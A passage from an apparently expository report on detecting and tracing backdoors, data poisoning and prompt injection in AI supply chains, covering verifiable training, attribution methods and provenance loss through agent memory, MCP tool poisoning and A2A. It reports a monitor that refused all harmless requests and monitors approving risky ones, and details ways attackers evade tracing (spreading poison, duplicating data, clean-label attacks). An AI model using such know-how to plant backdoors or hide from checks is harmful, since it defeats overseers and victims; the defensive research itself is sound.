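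*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) checks single steps instead of long stretches and replays them exactly, which leaves much less room for error. The software runs on the trainer's machines. It records a hash of the data and a compact fingerprint of the weights at every step, and it repeats a random 1% of the steps. Outsiders can read the resulting certificate without retraining anything. On a model with two billion parameters, the software added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use.

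Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection of hidden data in the amounts that earlier studies found sufficient for poisoning, but they spread the hidden data evenly over the run. If an attacker put 250 documents into 250 different steps, checking 1% of the steps would catch at least one document with probability 1 − 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 0.92. If all 250 were in one step, the probability would be 1%. The practical version also relies on a deliberately scrambled program that the trainer supposedly can't forge or alter. This seems like the weakest part of the design, since the trainer has the program on its own machines and can study it indefinitely.

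### Training on a chip that signs its record

Some processors can set aside a protected area, known as a trusted execution environment, which even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, use one to connect a model to its training data:

1. The firm loads its training program into the protected area, and the hardware hashes the program.
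2. The program reads the dialogues, the model's design and the settings, and trains the model.
3. The chip signs a statement that links these inputs to the finished model, with a key that the owner can't reach.
4. The bank checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate, and checks that the program's hash belongs to a training program it trusts.

The data and weights can stay secret, but someone the bank trusts has to read the program, because a hash doesn't show what the code does. A sound program trains on the same data that it records, so swapping the data would change the record. This prevents an intruder from hashing the clean dialogues and training on a poisoned copy.

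*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) extends the idea to a chain of companies. Each stage, from preparing the data to deploying the model, produces a signed record, and a verifier can check that nobody skipped a stage or ran one out of order. The researchers tried it while fine-tuning two small models, the language model BERT and a model that ranks search results. Erfan and colleagues describe a third system, AICert, which ties the training settings, dataset hashes and outputs together in a hardware-based proof. AIBoMGen, which signs a bill of materials during training, records much of the same information. Running it in a protected area would make that record harder to forge.

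Protected hardware adds less computing overhead than the mathematical proofs. Spoczynski and colleagues cite tests of a fine-tuning system in which protection slowed models such as Llama 2 by less than 10%. The main known weaknesses are physical tampering and side channels, which leak secrets through clues such as timing. They leave both to separate defences. The bank also has to trust the chip maker. That is probably acceptable for a bank that already runs its business on the same companies' chips, but it would be a more serious objection between rival governments.

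### Proofs that keep the data hidden

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how one works for AI. The firm training the model first makes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the data and weights without revealing them. It then writes each training step as a long list of equations. Most of these are sums of products, because training consists largely of matrix multiplication. A method called sumcheck lets the verifier check a very large sum without adding it up.

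Suppose the firm claims that g(x, y) = 1 + 2x + 3xy sums to 11 over the four cases where x and y are each 0 or 1.

1. The firm adds up over y and sends what remains, 2 + 7x. The verifier tries x = 0 and x = 1, gets 2 + 9 = 11, and continues.
2. The verifier picks a random x, say 5, for which 2 + 7x is 37. The firm sends g(5, y), which is 11 + 15y. Trying y = 0 and y = 1 gives 11 + 26 = 37.
3. The verifier picks a random y, say 4, for which 11 + 15y is 71. It then checks the single value g(5, 4) = 71 against the commitment.

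If the firm had claimed 12, it would have had to send a false line in the first round. Two different lines cross at most once, so unless the random x fell on the crossing, the false claim would carry over to the next round and eventually fail the final check. Real systems choose x from so many numbers that the chance of this is negligible. A sum of about a million terms takes only 20 rounds. For functions that are awkward to write as sums, such as exponentials, the firm proves that each input-output pair it used appears in an agreed table. The protocol also masks the numbers exchanged so they don't reveal the data.

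Checking such a proof takes seconds at most, but making one is slow. Proofs of full training have mostly involved very small models. *zkDL* (2023) introduced a zero-knowledge proof of deep-learning training that, according to Liu and Sharma, takes less than a second per step for a model of 10 million parameters. Kaizen, a 2024 system that proves each step of full training, took much longer on a model of about the same size. VeriLoRA made larger models feasible by proving LoRA fine-tuning, which changes only a small add-on to the model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) also proves LoRA fine-tuning, as well as that all the examples came from an approved dataset and stayed within set quotas. The firm could use this to show that no supplier provided more than 5% of the dialogues, without revealing any of them.

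Xia and colleagues collected the computing overheads of the fine-tuning systems. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the overheads of earlier proofs and introduces a system that proves a model's results instead of its training.

| System | What it proves | Largest model reported | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Each step of full training | 10.1 million parameters | 882 seconds per step |
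| VeriLoRA | Each LoRA step | 13 billion | 122–249 seconds per step for models of 3–13 billion |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Each LoRA step, with rules on the data | Not reported | 17–31 seconds per step |
| zkLLMPoT | A finished model's score on chosen text | 13 billion | 131 seconds, once, for the parts measured |

These figures give an idea of the scale, but they don't rank the systems because they come from different hardware and settings. At 249 seconds per step, proving a fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps would take 69 hours. VeriLoRA's proofs take about a thousand times as long as the training, so the same run without proofs would take around four minutes. A firm might accept that delay for one important model, but probably not for every version it tries.

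These proofs would protect the firm's dialogues but not its training methods. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that the public program that checks the proof effectively contains the training procedure.

Another difficulty, according to *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026), is that existing proof systems use exact whole-number arithmetic, whereas graphics processors round as they go, so the proof describes a slightly different computation from ordinary training. The paper proposes a design that would check the processor's own arithmetic and keep the training procedure private. The developer would publish hashes of its plan, data and starting weights before training, and hashes of intermediate results during it. An auditor's device would record the traffic between machines.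 The auditor would then pick random entries from the intermediate results, and the developer would prove only those entries correct.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest checking a sample of 4,605 entries. This check would miss an error affecting 1% of all entries only about once in 10²⁰ tries, but it would find an error affecting one entry in a million less than 0.5% of the time.

They estimate that the design would add 2–10% to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model, excluding the cost of making the proofs, and that a working version could be ready in about three years. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, had put the overhead of older methods at about 500,000 times the cost of training. The new estimate is for a design nobody has built. Three years looks optimistic, because the design still has thirteen open problems and doesn't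 yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token.

Liang and colleagues avoid most of the work by ignoring the training history. The firm commits to its finished weights before the auditor chooses some text, so it can't tune the model to the test. The firm then proves how well the model predicts that text. An auditor could use this to test a secret model for the bank's backdoor, but only one who already knew the odd phrase would have a reason to include it. Liang and colleagues warn that their certificate does not guarantee safety or provenance.

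### What a valid proof leaves open

If the fine-tuning firm's dialogues contained the poisoned examples from the start, the firm could commit to the dataset, train on it exactly as declared and get a valid proof. Every method described here would pass the model. Duddu and colleagues rely on an outside certifier to verify where the data came from, since no computation on a file can show who wrote it. The bank would also need the contractors' records or the crawler's logs.

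The firm might also prove how it trained a clean model and then deliver a different one. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest requiring a declared training history for any model in large-scale use. If the bank has the model file, it can compare hashes, although the repackager's quantised copy won't match. If the bank reaches the model through another company's interface, the provider would have to prove which model gave each answer. In figures collected by Xia and colleagues, such a proof took 803 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model reading 2,048 tokens.

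A proof of how a model was fine-tuned doesn't cover its base model. Jia and colleagues would require a separate proof for every earlier model it was built from, and honest companies could fail through bad luck. If each honest proof passes 95% of the time, all three proofs in a chain will pass only 86% of the time.

When something has gone wrong, a valid proof is still useful because it rules out any secret change to the training data that was large enough to detect. Liu and Sharma's certificate also lets an outsider check whether a particular text was in the training data. If investigators found the odd phrase on the bookkeeping website, they could ask each developer in the chain that had such a certificate whether its model had trained on that page. The check relies on hashes of the text, so it would miss a reworded copy.

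## Tracing harmful behaviour back to the data or contributor that caused it

Suppose the fine-tuning firm in the bank's chain proves that it trained only on its 50,000 customer-service dialogues. Tests then show that its model pays the unknown account while the base model doesn't. The dialogues are the most likely source, and to find which of them caused the behaviour, the firm should start by searching for the odd phrase. If the attacker disguised the phrase and the search finds nothing, the firm could retrain the model without each dialogue in turn and see when the behaviour disappears, but that would take 50,000 training runs. Training-data attribution methods try to estimate each dialogue's influence from a single training run.

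### Estimating the influence of one example

Most methods start from gradients. A text's gradient lists, for each of the model's weights, how fast the loss (the model's error on that text) would rise if that weight increased. Training on the text moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. If two texts have similar gradients, a step that improves the model's prediction of one also improves its prediction of the other.

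Influence functions, which came from statistics, use gradients to estimate what would happen if someone removed one example and retrained. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula as

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training example, z′ is the bad output with the prompt that produced it, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss at the end of training. The ᵀ transposes the first gradient so that the product is a single number. The Hessian, H, measures how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. The curvature matters because the rest of the data constrains some weights so tightly that dropping one example would barely move them. A positive score means z made the bad output more likely.

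TracIn leaves out H and follows the training run instead. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, describe a version that uses saved checkpoints:

TracIn(z, z′) = Σₜ (ηₜ/b) ∇L(z; θₜ) · ∇L(z′; θₜ)

θₜ stands for the weights at checkpoint t, ηₜ for the learning rate (the size of the training step) and b for the number of examples in each step. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. A training step on z changes the loss on z′ by roughly the learning rate times this product, and TracIn adds up the changes over the checkpoints.

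Suppose a model has only two weights and one checkpoint, the bad payment has the gradient (3, 4), and η/b is 0.1. If H has 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the influence function halves the first weight's contribution.

| Training example | Gradient | TracIn | Influence function | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned dialogue | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.5 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| Ordinary dialogue that the model predicts badly | (5, 0) | 1.5 | 7.5 | 0.6 |
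| Dialogue in which an agent refuses to pay | (0, −2) | −0.8 | −8.0 | −0.8 |

For the poisoned dialogue, TracIn gives 0.1 × (0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4) = 0.5, and the influence function gives 1.8/2 + 3.2/1 = 4.1. The poisoned dialogue's gradient points in the same direction as the bad payment's, but both methods rank the ordinary dialogue first because its gradient is five times as long. Cosine similarity compares only direction, so it ranks the poisoned dialogue first.

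In a real model, H is far too big to compute. With 7 billion weights it would have 49 billion billion entries, so researchers approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has settled at a minimum of the loss, but Sindlinger and colleagues note that this is rarely true of neural networks.

More fundamentally, measuring the effect of removing a single example may be the wrong test. If an attacker planted 250 similar dialogues, removing any one would leave 249 to keep the backdoor working. Each dialogue could correctly score near zero, even though together they are the whole cause of the backdoor.

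### Testing groups and correcting for gradient size

Poison Forensics, which Shan and colleagues published in 2022, tests groups of examples. Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *UTrace*, describe how it works:

1. The investigator clusters the training examples by their gradients.
2. The investigator approximately unlearns one cluster, adjusting the weights as though the model had never trained on it.
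3. If this has no effect on the bad output, the investigator treats the cluster as innocent and discards it.
4. The investigator clusters what is left and repeats the process until there is nothing more to discard.

An attacker can defeat this kind of elimination by ensuring that the attack doesn't depend on any single group of data. Rose and colleagues showed this for data grouped by owner. In an idealised setting, even perfect unlearning fails to identify the source if two owners hold copies of the same poisoned data. Removing either owner's data leaves the other copy in place, so neither owner appears responsible.

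Hammoudeh and Lowd kept the gradient comparison but fixed the problem with gradient length. They trained image classifiers on 10,000 pictures of frogs and aeroplanes, plus 150 handwritten zeros labelled "aeroplane". Classifiers trained without the zeros labelled new zeros almost at random, while those trained with them always chose "aeroplane", so the 150 zeros were clearly responsible. Yet none of the standard methods consistently ranked zeros among the five most influential examples, and influence functions ranked frogs highest.

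The model had learned the zeros too well. They were so easy that their loss soon fell far below that of the other pictures, often by several orders of magnitude, and their gradients shrank with it. Poisoned data often behaves like this, because a trigger is an easy pattern to learn. The correction is to divide each gradient by its length:

GAS(z, z′) = Σₜ (ηₜ/b) cos(∇L(z; θₜ), ∇L(z′; θₜ))

With this change, the top five were consistently zeros. Having copies elsewhere in the data also doesn't lower a poisoned example's score, so GAS avoids the weakness that makes unlearning fail.

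Hammoudeh and Lowd also use the scores to judge whether an output was the target of an attack. An attacker who can add only a few examples needs each one to have a strong effect, so a targeted output should have an unusual number of very influential examples. The influence behind an ordinary mistake is usually weak and spread over many examples. The fine-tuning firm could run this check before accusing anyone. If the cause was instead a prompt injection in the invoice, no small group of dialogues should stand out.

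### Results on language models

Comparing gradient directions may not be enough to find poisoned training data in language models. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three chat models of 7–8 billion parameters on 5,000 instruction examples. In 5% of the examples, they put the trigger "TY" before the instruction and changed the tone of the answer. The resulting backdoor worked more than 99% of the time. They then gave each attribution method a triggered answer and had it return the 250 most influential examples. For six existing methods, including influence functions and TracIn, 4–8% of the returned examples were poisoned, compared with the 5% expected from random selection. LESS, the one that compares gradient directions, did best of the six on two of the three models, but fewer than 8% of the examples it returned for those models were poisoned.

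Their own method, representation-gradient tracing, got at least 99.7% right on all three models. It uses hidden states, the numbers a model computes partway through processing a text, instead of the weights. For each training example, it records the hidden state at the end of the prompt, which summarises the request. It also records how the hidden state at the start of the answer would have to change to make that answer more likely. It joins the two records into one vector and compares this with the bad output's vector using cosine similarity. On one 7-billion-parameter model, a similar search for harmful training examples took about 22 minutes, compared with 20 hours for influence functions.

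All the poisoned examples began with the same two letters, which made this impressive result easier to achieve than it looks. Anyone who knew the trigger could have found them with a text search, which was not among the six methods used for comparison. In a second experiment, closer to what an investigator would need, Li and colleagues mixed 100 examples containing a false fact, such as "Na" as the symbol for silver, into 900 clean ones. Of the 100 examples their method ranked highest, 88–98% contained the planted error, depending on the model and the fact.

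Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, use no gradients at all. Their system, CodeTracer, investigates models that suggest code to programmers. After someone reports a dangerous suggestion, it works in three stages:

1. A language model reads the suggestion and writes a description of what makes it unsafe, leaving out details such as variable names.
2. A search program finds the 500 training files with functions most similar to the unsafe code.
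3. The language model reads each of these files and decides whether it does the same unsafe thing.

The main tests usually mixed 20 poisoned files with 80,000 clean ones. Across eight attacks and three types of security flaw, CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files, while Poison Forensics missed between 17% and 89%. CodeTracer cost about 33 cents per report. It also remained effective when attackers padded their code with irrelevant lines or added comments meant to mislead the judging model.

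False alarms are a bigger problem than the published rate suggests. In one test, CodeTracer flagged 40 of the 80,000 clean files, which Gao and colleagues round to a false-positive rate of 0.00. But there were only 20 poisoned files, so the test produced two flagged clean files for every poisoned one. A person could check 60 files in an afternoon, so the list is useful, but being on it doesn't prove that a file is poisoned.

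CodeTracer also looks for files that resemble the bad output, which may not be the files that caused it. It would probably find nothing in the experiments of Clarke and colleagues, where training on lists of numbers made a model answer in German. Gradient methods could in principle trace such a case, because they don't depend on what the text is about.

### Searching a pretraining corpus

These experiments all concern fine-tuning. If the poisoned data entered at the start of the chain, on the bookkeeping website, the investigator has to search the base model's training data, which may contain billions of documents.

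In November 2026 Sindlinger and colleagues reported a test of whether influence methods work on this kind of data. They trained small models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. They then trained a second model without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact, and checked whether it had failed to learn the missing item. They used three influence methods to rank sentences by how much they had helped the first model learn it. The top-ranked sentences were relevant on average, but they didn't always contain the construction or fact in question. How often they did depended on the method, the size of the model and the construction or fact being traced. Scoring every sentence took too much compute even at this size, so they scored a sample of five million.

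Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study of larger models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential only 30–55% of the time. This may be only partly a failure of tracing, because a model can pick up part of a fact from related passages that never state it, and those passages do influence the answer. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes the same gap between the texts that influence an answer and the texts that state it, and reports that it narrows with scale.

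According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), plain keyword search is better than gradient methods at attributing model behaviour to training data on some benchmarks and worse on others. Attribution also gets worse when the data contains repeated information or misleading near-matches, both of which an attacker could add on purpose.

A shortlist of 500 documents out of billions would greatly help an investigator, even if it contained the document responsible only half the time. But Sindlinger and colleagues looked for ordinary grammar and facts, and it is unclear whether the same methods would find a few hundred poisoned pages that an attacker had tried to hide.

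A partial list of the poisoned data also has limited use in repairing the model. *Potion* (Schoepf, 2024) points out that any poison the investigator misses can bring the trigger back, even after full retraining. If an attacker planted 1,000 documents and the investigator found 700, the remaining 300 would still be more than the 250 that were enough to create Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor.

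### Training shared between organisations

In federated learning, several organisations train one model without showing each other their data. Suppose 100 banks use it to build a model that sorts invoices into "safe" and "suspicious". A server sends each bank the current model. Each bank trains it on its own invoices and returns only the changes to the weights, called an update. The server averages the updates and starts another round. One dishonest bank could train the model to label a certain kind of fraudulent invoice as safe, and the server would never see the invoices that bank used.

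Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, trace such attacks with a system called FLForensics. During training, the server saves the shared model and every participant's update at regular intervals. After someone finds a misclassified invoice, the server gives each participant i a score:

sᵢ = −Σₜ αₜ ∇ℓ(x, y; wₜ) · gᵢₜ

Here x is the invoice, y is the wrong answer the model gave, ℓ is the loss, wₜ is the shared model in saved round t, αₜ is the learning rate and gᵢₜ is the participant's update. The score is essentially TracIn with a participant's update in place of a training example. A high score means the participant pushed the model towards the wrong answer.

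An honest bank can also score highly if nearly all of its invoices are safe, because its updates then push the model towards answering "safe" about everything. FLForensics therefore calculates a second score for a random input with the same label. The honest bank scores highly on both, while the attacker scores highly mainly on the real target. The system then clusters the participants by their two scores.

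In tests with 40 or 100 participants, a fifth of them malicious, FLForensics classified 95–100% of participants correctly. Attackers could hide by poisoning only some rounds, but this also weakened the attack. When each attacker poisoned a random 20% of rounds, the system missed 35% of the attackers, and the backdoor worked only 20% of the time.

The saved updates for a small image classifier took 15 gigabytes. If 100 participants trained a 7-billion-parameter model and the server kept 150 rounds of updates at two bytes per parameter, the updates would take about 210 terabytes (14 gigabytes × 100 × 150). A large company could store that, and LoRA updates would be much smaller.

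### Evidence that privacy methods hide

FLForensics needs access to each participant's update, but many privacy methods hide individual updates because they can reveal details of the data behind them. In secure aggregation, participants mask their updates with random numbers that cancel out in the total. If three banks' updates for one weight are 4, 5 and 6, the server can recover only their sum, 15. It can train the model with that total, but it cannot identify which bank pushed the model towards the wrong answer.

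Rose and colleagues designed UTrace to keep the evidence without letting anyone read it. Each data owner splits its data into pieces that look random on their own and sends them to different servers. The servers train the model together by exchanging messages, and none of them sees the data. During training they also save compressed gradients for every example, split up in the same way. After an incident, they jointly calculate a GAS-style score for each owner and reveal only the resulting ranking. They don't reveal scores for individual examples because those could show whether a particular person's record was in the data.

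Each owner's score is the average of its highest-scoring examples, often the top 32. Suppose 32 of an owner's 5,000 examples are poisoned and score 0.9, while the rest score about zero. The average of the top 32 is 0.9, but the average over all 5,000 would be less than 0.006, and the owner would look innocent.

Privacy law may require an owner to delete its data after training. UTrace can still trace an attack without that data because it uses saved gradients. A regulator might object that the gradients come from personal data too.

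With ten owners and a simple backdoor, UTrace identified over 95% of the malicious owners and wrongly flagged at most 0.02% of the honest ones. It did much worse on clean-label attacks, in which the attacker slightly alters examples but keeps their correct labels, so a reviewer sees nothing wrong.

| Attack on an image classifier | Malicious owners identified, if there was one | If there were four |
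|---|---|---|
| BadNets (visible trigger, wrong labels) | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| Witches' Brew (clean-label) | 50.0% | 0% |
| Sleeper Agent (clean-label) | 35.3% | 0.2% |

These figures use a strict threshold meant to keep false accusations very rare. The rankings were much better. For Witches' Brew, the top-ranked owner was always malicious. UTrace therefore seems good for deciding whom to investigate first, even where its scores are too weak to support an accusation. FLForensics did better on the one clean-label attack that Jia, Fang and colleagues tried. It caught every malicious participant, but it also flagged about 6% of the honest ones, which would be five banks out of 80.

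Privacy also makes tracing slow. For a small image classifier on a fast local network, preparing the evidence took 374 hours, or 1,372 hours with protection against servers that actively cheat. A single trace then took less than four minutes, or between two and six hours with delays typical of long-distance connections. That wait is acceptable for a serious incident, but training a large language model this way is far from feasible.

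### From a document to an author

Even a correct trace leads only to a training example or a participant, which may not be enough to identify the attacker. If it leads to one of the fine-tuning firm's dialogues, the firm still needs its record of which contractor wrote it. If it leads to a web page, the site may only have copied the text. In federated learning, the participant it identifies may be an honest bank with an intruder in its systems.

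Someone could also use the tracing system to frame a rival. CodeTracer and UTrace both assume that the people reporting incidents are honest. Gao and colleagues suggest having a person review each report, and Rose and colleagues point to cryptographic commitments, which make it harder to invent an incident afterwards.

The bank also can't run most of these methods itself, because they require the dialogues and often checkpoints, which the fine-tuning firm holds. The firm is itself a suspect, and it could delete the poisoned dialogues before searching and then report that it had found nothing. A signed hash of the dataset, made at the time of training, would expose this if the bank or an auditor can check the searched data against it.

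The best way to confirm a trace is to remove the suspected examples, retrain, and see whether the behaviour goes away. A second run, without the same number of randomly chosen examples, provides a comparison. This takes two fine-tuning runs instead of 50,000. Gao and colleagues checked CodeTracer by removing the files it flagged, after which the attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time.

But even this test shows only what the behaviour depended on. Clarke and colleagues' German backdoor depended on both the clean and the poisoned lists, so the innocent supplier of the clean lists would also have failed the test.

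### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

If nobody will hand over the data, the bank can examine the model itself, but this may not reveal the backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, for some models, a backdoor cannot feasibly be found this way. In their own example, a bank hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change any application very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier approves it.

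"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" first describes a backdoor that can be added to any classifier and that an inspector can't detect if they can only send it inputs and read the answers. Suppose a company trains a classifier to assess loan applications for a bank and adds a hidden check for a digital signature. If certain small details of an application form a valid signature, the classifier gives the answer the company wants. Otherwise it behaves normally. Finding an input on which the backdoored and clean versions differ would amount to forging a signature, so no efficient test can find one as long as the signature scheme is secure. Seeing some of the altered applications wouldn't help the bank produce another.

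The second result is stronger because it holds even when the inspector gets the full model, the training data and the random numbers used in training. The company trains on the right data with the right algorithm, and cheats only by choosing random numbers that contain a pattern it can exploit with its key. To tell these numbers from honestly chosen ones, an inspector would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. If they are right, no practical inspection can do noticeably better than guessing.

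In that case the tracing methods would be useless too. The training data is clean, so whichever examples they ranked highest would be innocent.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved the second result only for random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer, so the theorem doesn't show that every backdoor is undetectable. Both are simple kinds of model, and large language models are neither. The result also requires an attacker who controls the random numbers, and a website owner doesn't control them.

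Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that if an attacker who can only poison data can teach a model to recognise a trigger through labelled examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn to recognise it too. In experiments on four language models of 7–9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked and stayed hidden from the defender.

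However, the defender needs enough examples of inputs that do and don't trigger the backdoor, and the bank may have only one strange invoice. The result also doesn't apply to attackers who write to the weights directly, tamper with the random numbers, or design their poisoned text around a secret key.

The bank should therefore worry more about the base model's developer and the repackager than about the owner of the bookkeeping website, who can only plant text. The developer controls the random numbers, and the repackager can edit the weights. No test of the finished file can clear either of them for certain, so the bank needs evidence of how they made it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply the random numbers, or that several parties generate them together. The scheme of Choi and colleagues, in which a hash of the training data determines the random seed, also takes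 most of the choice of random numbers away from the developer. The equivalent check on the repackager is to redo the quantisation.

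## How the author of an instruction is lost among documents, tools and agents

If the odd phrase was part of a prompt injection rather than a backdoor, the bank has to work out which text led to the payment and who wrote it. Both are hard because the model receives everything as one continuous text, and programs that pass text along tend to drop the author's name.

### Why role markers don't bind the model

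Before the bank's agent acts, ordinary software assembles a prompt by joining the bank's standing rules, an employee's request, passages from stored documents and replies from tools into one sequence of tokens. A marker before each part gives its role, such as system, user or tool. Developers train the model to obey text under the system and user markers and to treat text under the tool marker as information.

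But a marker is just more tokens. An operating system checks permissions in code, so a program without permission to open a file can't open it. A language model has no such check. Any token can affect the ones that follow, and the model follows the markers only to the extent that it learned to in training.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much models rely on role markers to tell who wrote a text. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role markers and trained a simple classifier to recognise the marker from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the marker's effect. They then put users' messages from 200 real conversations under tool markers. In four open models, the way the messages sounded outweighed the markers, with the classifier still giving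 "user" a probability of 76–88% and "tool" less than 20%.

The same measurement predicted whether agents would obey a hidden command. In 1,000 trials, an agent summarised a web page containing the same hidden command to send a private file to an outsider, but with varying text around it. The agent obeyed 2% of the time when the command registered least as user text, and 70% when it registered most. The models had 20–120 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better. Ye and colleagues argue that models which resist such commands mostly recognise familiar attacks and still don't track where text came from.

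### One sentence from a supplier to a payment

Suppose one of the bank's suppliers sends a long contract. Someone has added a sentence to the effect that the supplier's invoices need no further approval and that the money should go to a new account. The bank's agent works with an agent at a payment company, a new party in the chain.

| Step | What the text has become | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
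| The bank's search software retrieves part of the contract | The sentence, in a short passage | The title page with its author and date, unless the software attaches them |
| One of the bank's agents summarises the passage | A plain statement that the invoices are approved | The quotation, so a reader can't tell that only the supplier said this |
| The agent saves a note in its memory | The bank's usual procedure for this supplier | The author, who now appears to be the bank, and the contract's date |
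| Weeks later, the agent asks the payment company's agent to pay | A request from the bank with valid credentials | The contract, which the payment company never saw |
| The payment company's agent pays | A line in a payment log | Any sign that outside text was involved |

This can happen without an attack on the summariser or the memory. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, gave agents notes saying that an action was authorised but that nobody had verified the authorisation. Summarisers dropped this warning entirely in 10–13% of outputs. Five models that compressed notes for memory lost the warning's meaning in 36–90% of cases.

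The loss changed later decisions. Hu asked safety monitors, models that approve or refuse an agent's actions, to judge 40 risky requests. When the note lost its "unverified" label, the approval rate rose from 5% to 60% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 6% to 98.5% for the hosted model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Some monitors ignored the label, and Mistral-7B approved everything with or without it. In a full chain of summariser, memory and monitor, three monitors approved 57–81% of the risky requests. A better summariser kept the warning 98% of the time, but approval was still 43–48%.

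With the label in place, one monitor refused all 16 harmless requests in the test. A bank whose agent behaved like that would probably turn the label off.

Agents can also attribute text to the wrong author when they save it to memory. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, had models read outside material during one task and write notes for later ones. In scenarios adapted from a public test of agents, 95.8–100% of the notes made from malicious material presented it as the user's own history, an established workflow or something like a confirmation. The prompts asked for helpful memories and didn't mention tracking sources, so the results may not apply to more careful systems.

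### Why searching for the words fails

The bank might search its records for the planted sentence, but after a summary and a memory note, little of the contract's wording may remain. Filters that look for suspicious wording have the same problem. In Xu and colleagues' tests with one model, 93.3% of attacks through memory succeeded when there was no defence. A content filter cut this to 20% on the simpler cases but made no difference when the attacker had used indirect wording.

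Text matching can also report a loss that didn't happen. One of Hu's memory compressors removed the literal "unverified" label from 60% of notes but lost the meaning in only 36%, because it reworded the warning in some notes.

It is better for the bank to search for a detail that had to stay unchanged for the attack to work, such as the account number in a note that redirects money. This won't help if the sentence only told the agent to skip a check, or if the contract is no longer in the archive when the agent uses the note. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, calls memory provenance underdeveloped and notes that memory systems often give little help in tracing where an item came from or how it influenced later actions.

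### Tool descriptions written by outsiders

An agent also reads tool descriptions, which nobody at the bank thinks of as documents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting models to outside tools. Each tool's operator writes a description in ordinary language, and the agent's software puts it into the prompt unchanged. In tool poisoning, the operator hides instructions in that description, so the model reads them before it has used any tool.

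Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, ran 45 such attacks against 18 models and 12 software configurations. Each agent had a harmless task, legitimate and malicious tools, and a planted secret. The attacks succeeded in 2,113 of 9,215 scored runs, or 22.9%. The success rate depended far more on the model than on the software around it. It was 0.4% for Claude Fable 5, 12.4% for GPT-5.5 and 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro, while nine of the 12 configurations fell between 23% and 26%. None of the 12 deliberately checked the descriptions.

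The attacks counted as successful did different amounts of harm. The secret demonstrably reached the attacker's server in 255 runs, and a request without the secret reached it in another 487. In 1,067 others, the agent called one of the malicious tools, which the researchers had built to record the call and send nothing, so the figure of 255 is a minimum.

An earlier benchmark, *MCPTox* (2025), produced higher figures. According to *Weighing the Envelope* (2026), *MCPTox* used 1,348 malicious cases built on 45 real MCP servers and found that more capable models were often easier to exploit. Its highest success rate was 72.8%, but it counted any harmful call the model produced as a success, whether or not the call ran. The pattern with capability doesn't hold generally. In the 2026 tests, Anthropic's newer models resisted much better than its older ones, while Mistral's newer large model did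 worse than its predecessor.

Tool poisoning can mislead an investigator about which company to suspect. A tool description supplied by one operator can make the agent misuse another operator's legitimate tool. The list of calls may then include only the legitimate tool, because the agent may never have called the poisoned one. The bank would need to know every tool description that was in the prompt at the time.

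Reading a tool's description afterwards is unreliable. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) points out that MCP has no way to pin a description to a version or a hash, so a server that passed an audit can behave differently later. Scanning descriptions on arrival helps a little. Shaikh and Montaruli tried a pattern-matching scanner that rejected 20 of their 45 attacks, along with 7.2% of harmless descriptions. They also reported their findings to four software vendors in five disclosures, all of which the vendors rejected.

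### Messages from another company's agent

The request to the payment company may travel over Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that lets agents find one another and exchange work. Each agent publishes a card describing its skills, and other agents read the card when choosing which agent to use. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) tested whether models could spot 260 malicious or suspicious cards. GPT-5.5 caught 92.3% of them and Mistral Nemo 25.8%. Cards written to win a higher ranking than they deserved were among the hardest to spot, and Claude Opus 4.8 caught only 57% of those.

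A verified sender can still send a false message. The payment company can verify that a request came from the bank's agent, but the protocol doesn't show whether anyone at the bank approved it. In *Agent-Canary-Mas*, Liu, Gai and colleagues (2026) studied this gap with 975 pairs of simulated business tasks on A2A and two other protocols. The tasks in each pair differed only in something a participant controlled, such as a false claim of approval.

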